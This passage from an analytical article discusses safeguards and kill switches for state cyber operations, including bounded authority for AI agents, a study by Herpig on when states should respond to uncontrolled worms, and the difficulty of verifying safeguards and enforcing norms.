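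The main weakness is that someone has to predict the effect, and planners who did not know a blackout would affect a hospital might leave the decision to the commander. Small effects can also add up. An agent authorized to interrupt any server for one minute might interrupt 500 at once, so its authority should limit the total effect as well as each action. The authority should also have an expiry date.

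### The interface study

Herpig's December 2025 study for interface focuses more on whether affected states should respond to an operation than on whether it is lawful. Herpig treats a worm without a reliable kill switch as a red flag that calls for a response once the victim is confident enough about who was responsible. The response could range from better defences or a public accusation to sanctions and, in extreme cases, lawful military force. Herpig also considers it risky to use AI-generated code that operators have not thoroughly reviewed.

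The study drew on a working group of 38 practitioners and researchers, which helped develop the proposals and concentrated on Chinese campaigns. Interface recruited members partly from alumni of its own forum. Between January and March 2025, it conducted 34 interviews, all with members of the group. 29 people answered a survey in March, 15 members attended a workshop in June, and 26 reviewed the draft along with other experts.

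These methods suit drafting a proposal and finding its weaknesses. They do not show that most governments accept the thresholds, or that responding to uncontrolled worms deters states from releasing them. Herpig hopes consistent responses by states will make the thresholds politically binding, but he observes that states often carry out wrongful operations without consequences.

### Checking safeguards from outside

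To apply Herpig's test, a victim must judge whether a kill switch is reliable. Investigators who recover a tool can run it in an isolated test network and move the clock past its expiry date to see whether it stops. They can also connect it to an industrial controller that isn't its target, or send it a stop signal. The tool's functions may indicate its purpose, and Herpig treats a built-in ability to wipe a whole network as a sign of hostile intent. A modular tool is harder to judge because its operators may add functions later.

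Much of the evidence remains with the operator. Investigators can tell from a tool's code that it accepts signed stop orders, but not whether anyone still has the key, whether lawyers reviewed the tool, or who approved its release. If an AI model runs on the operator's servers, investigators may recover only a short script, while the model's instructions and any limits on its actions stay on those servers. Even with a complete copy of the agent, they could not determine everything it might do in another network.

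Secrecy weakens enforcement because most careless operators can expect to go unpunished. Suppose victims discover half of all operations with inadequate safeguards, identify the responsible state in 40 per cent of those cases and respond to half of the states they identify. They would then respond to only 10 per cent of these operations. To remove the incentive to leave out safeguards, each response would have to do the operator at least ten times as much harm as it gained by leaving them out.

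Secrecy also prevents careful states from getting credit for their restraint. Publishing a tool's stop conditions would help defenders disable it, and outsiders cannot test general promises such as the National Cyber Force's principles.

Prosecutors face a similar obstacle, because the logs that could show what a commander knew usually belong to the commander's own government. A domestic court is more likely to obtain them, if the operators kept the logs and the law gives the court access.
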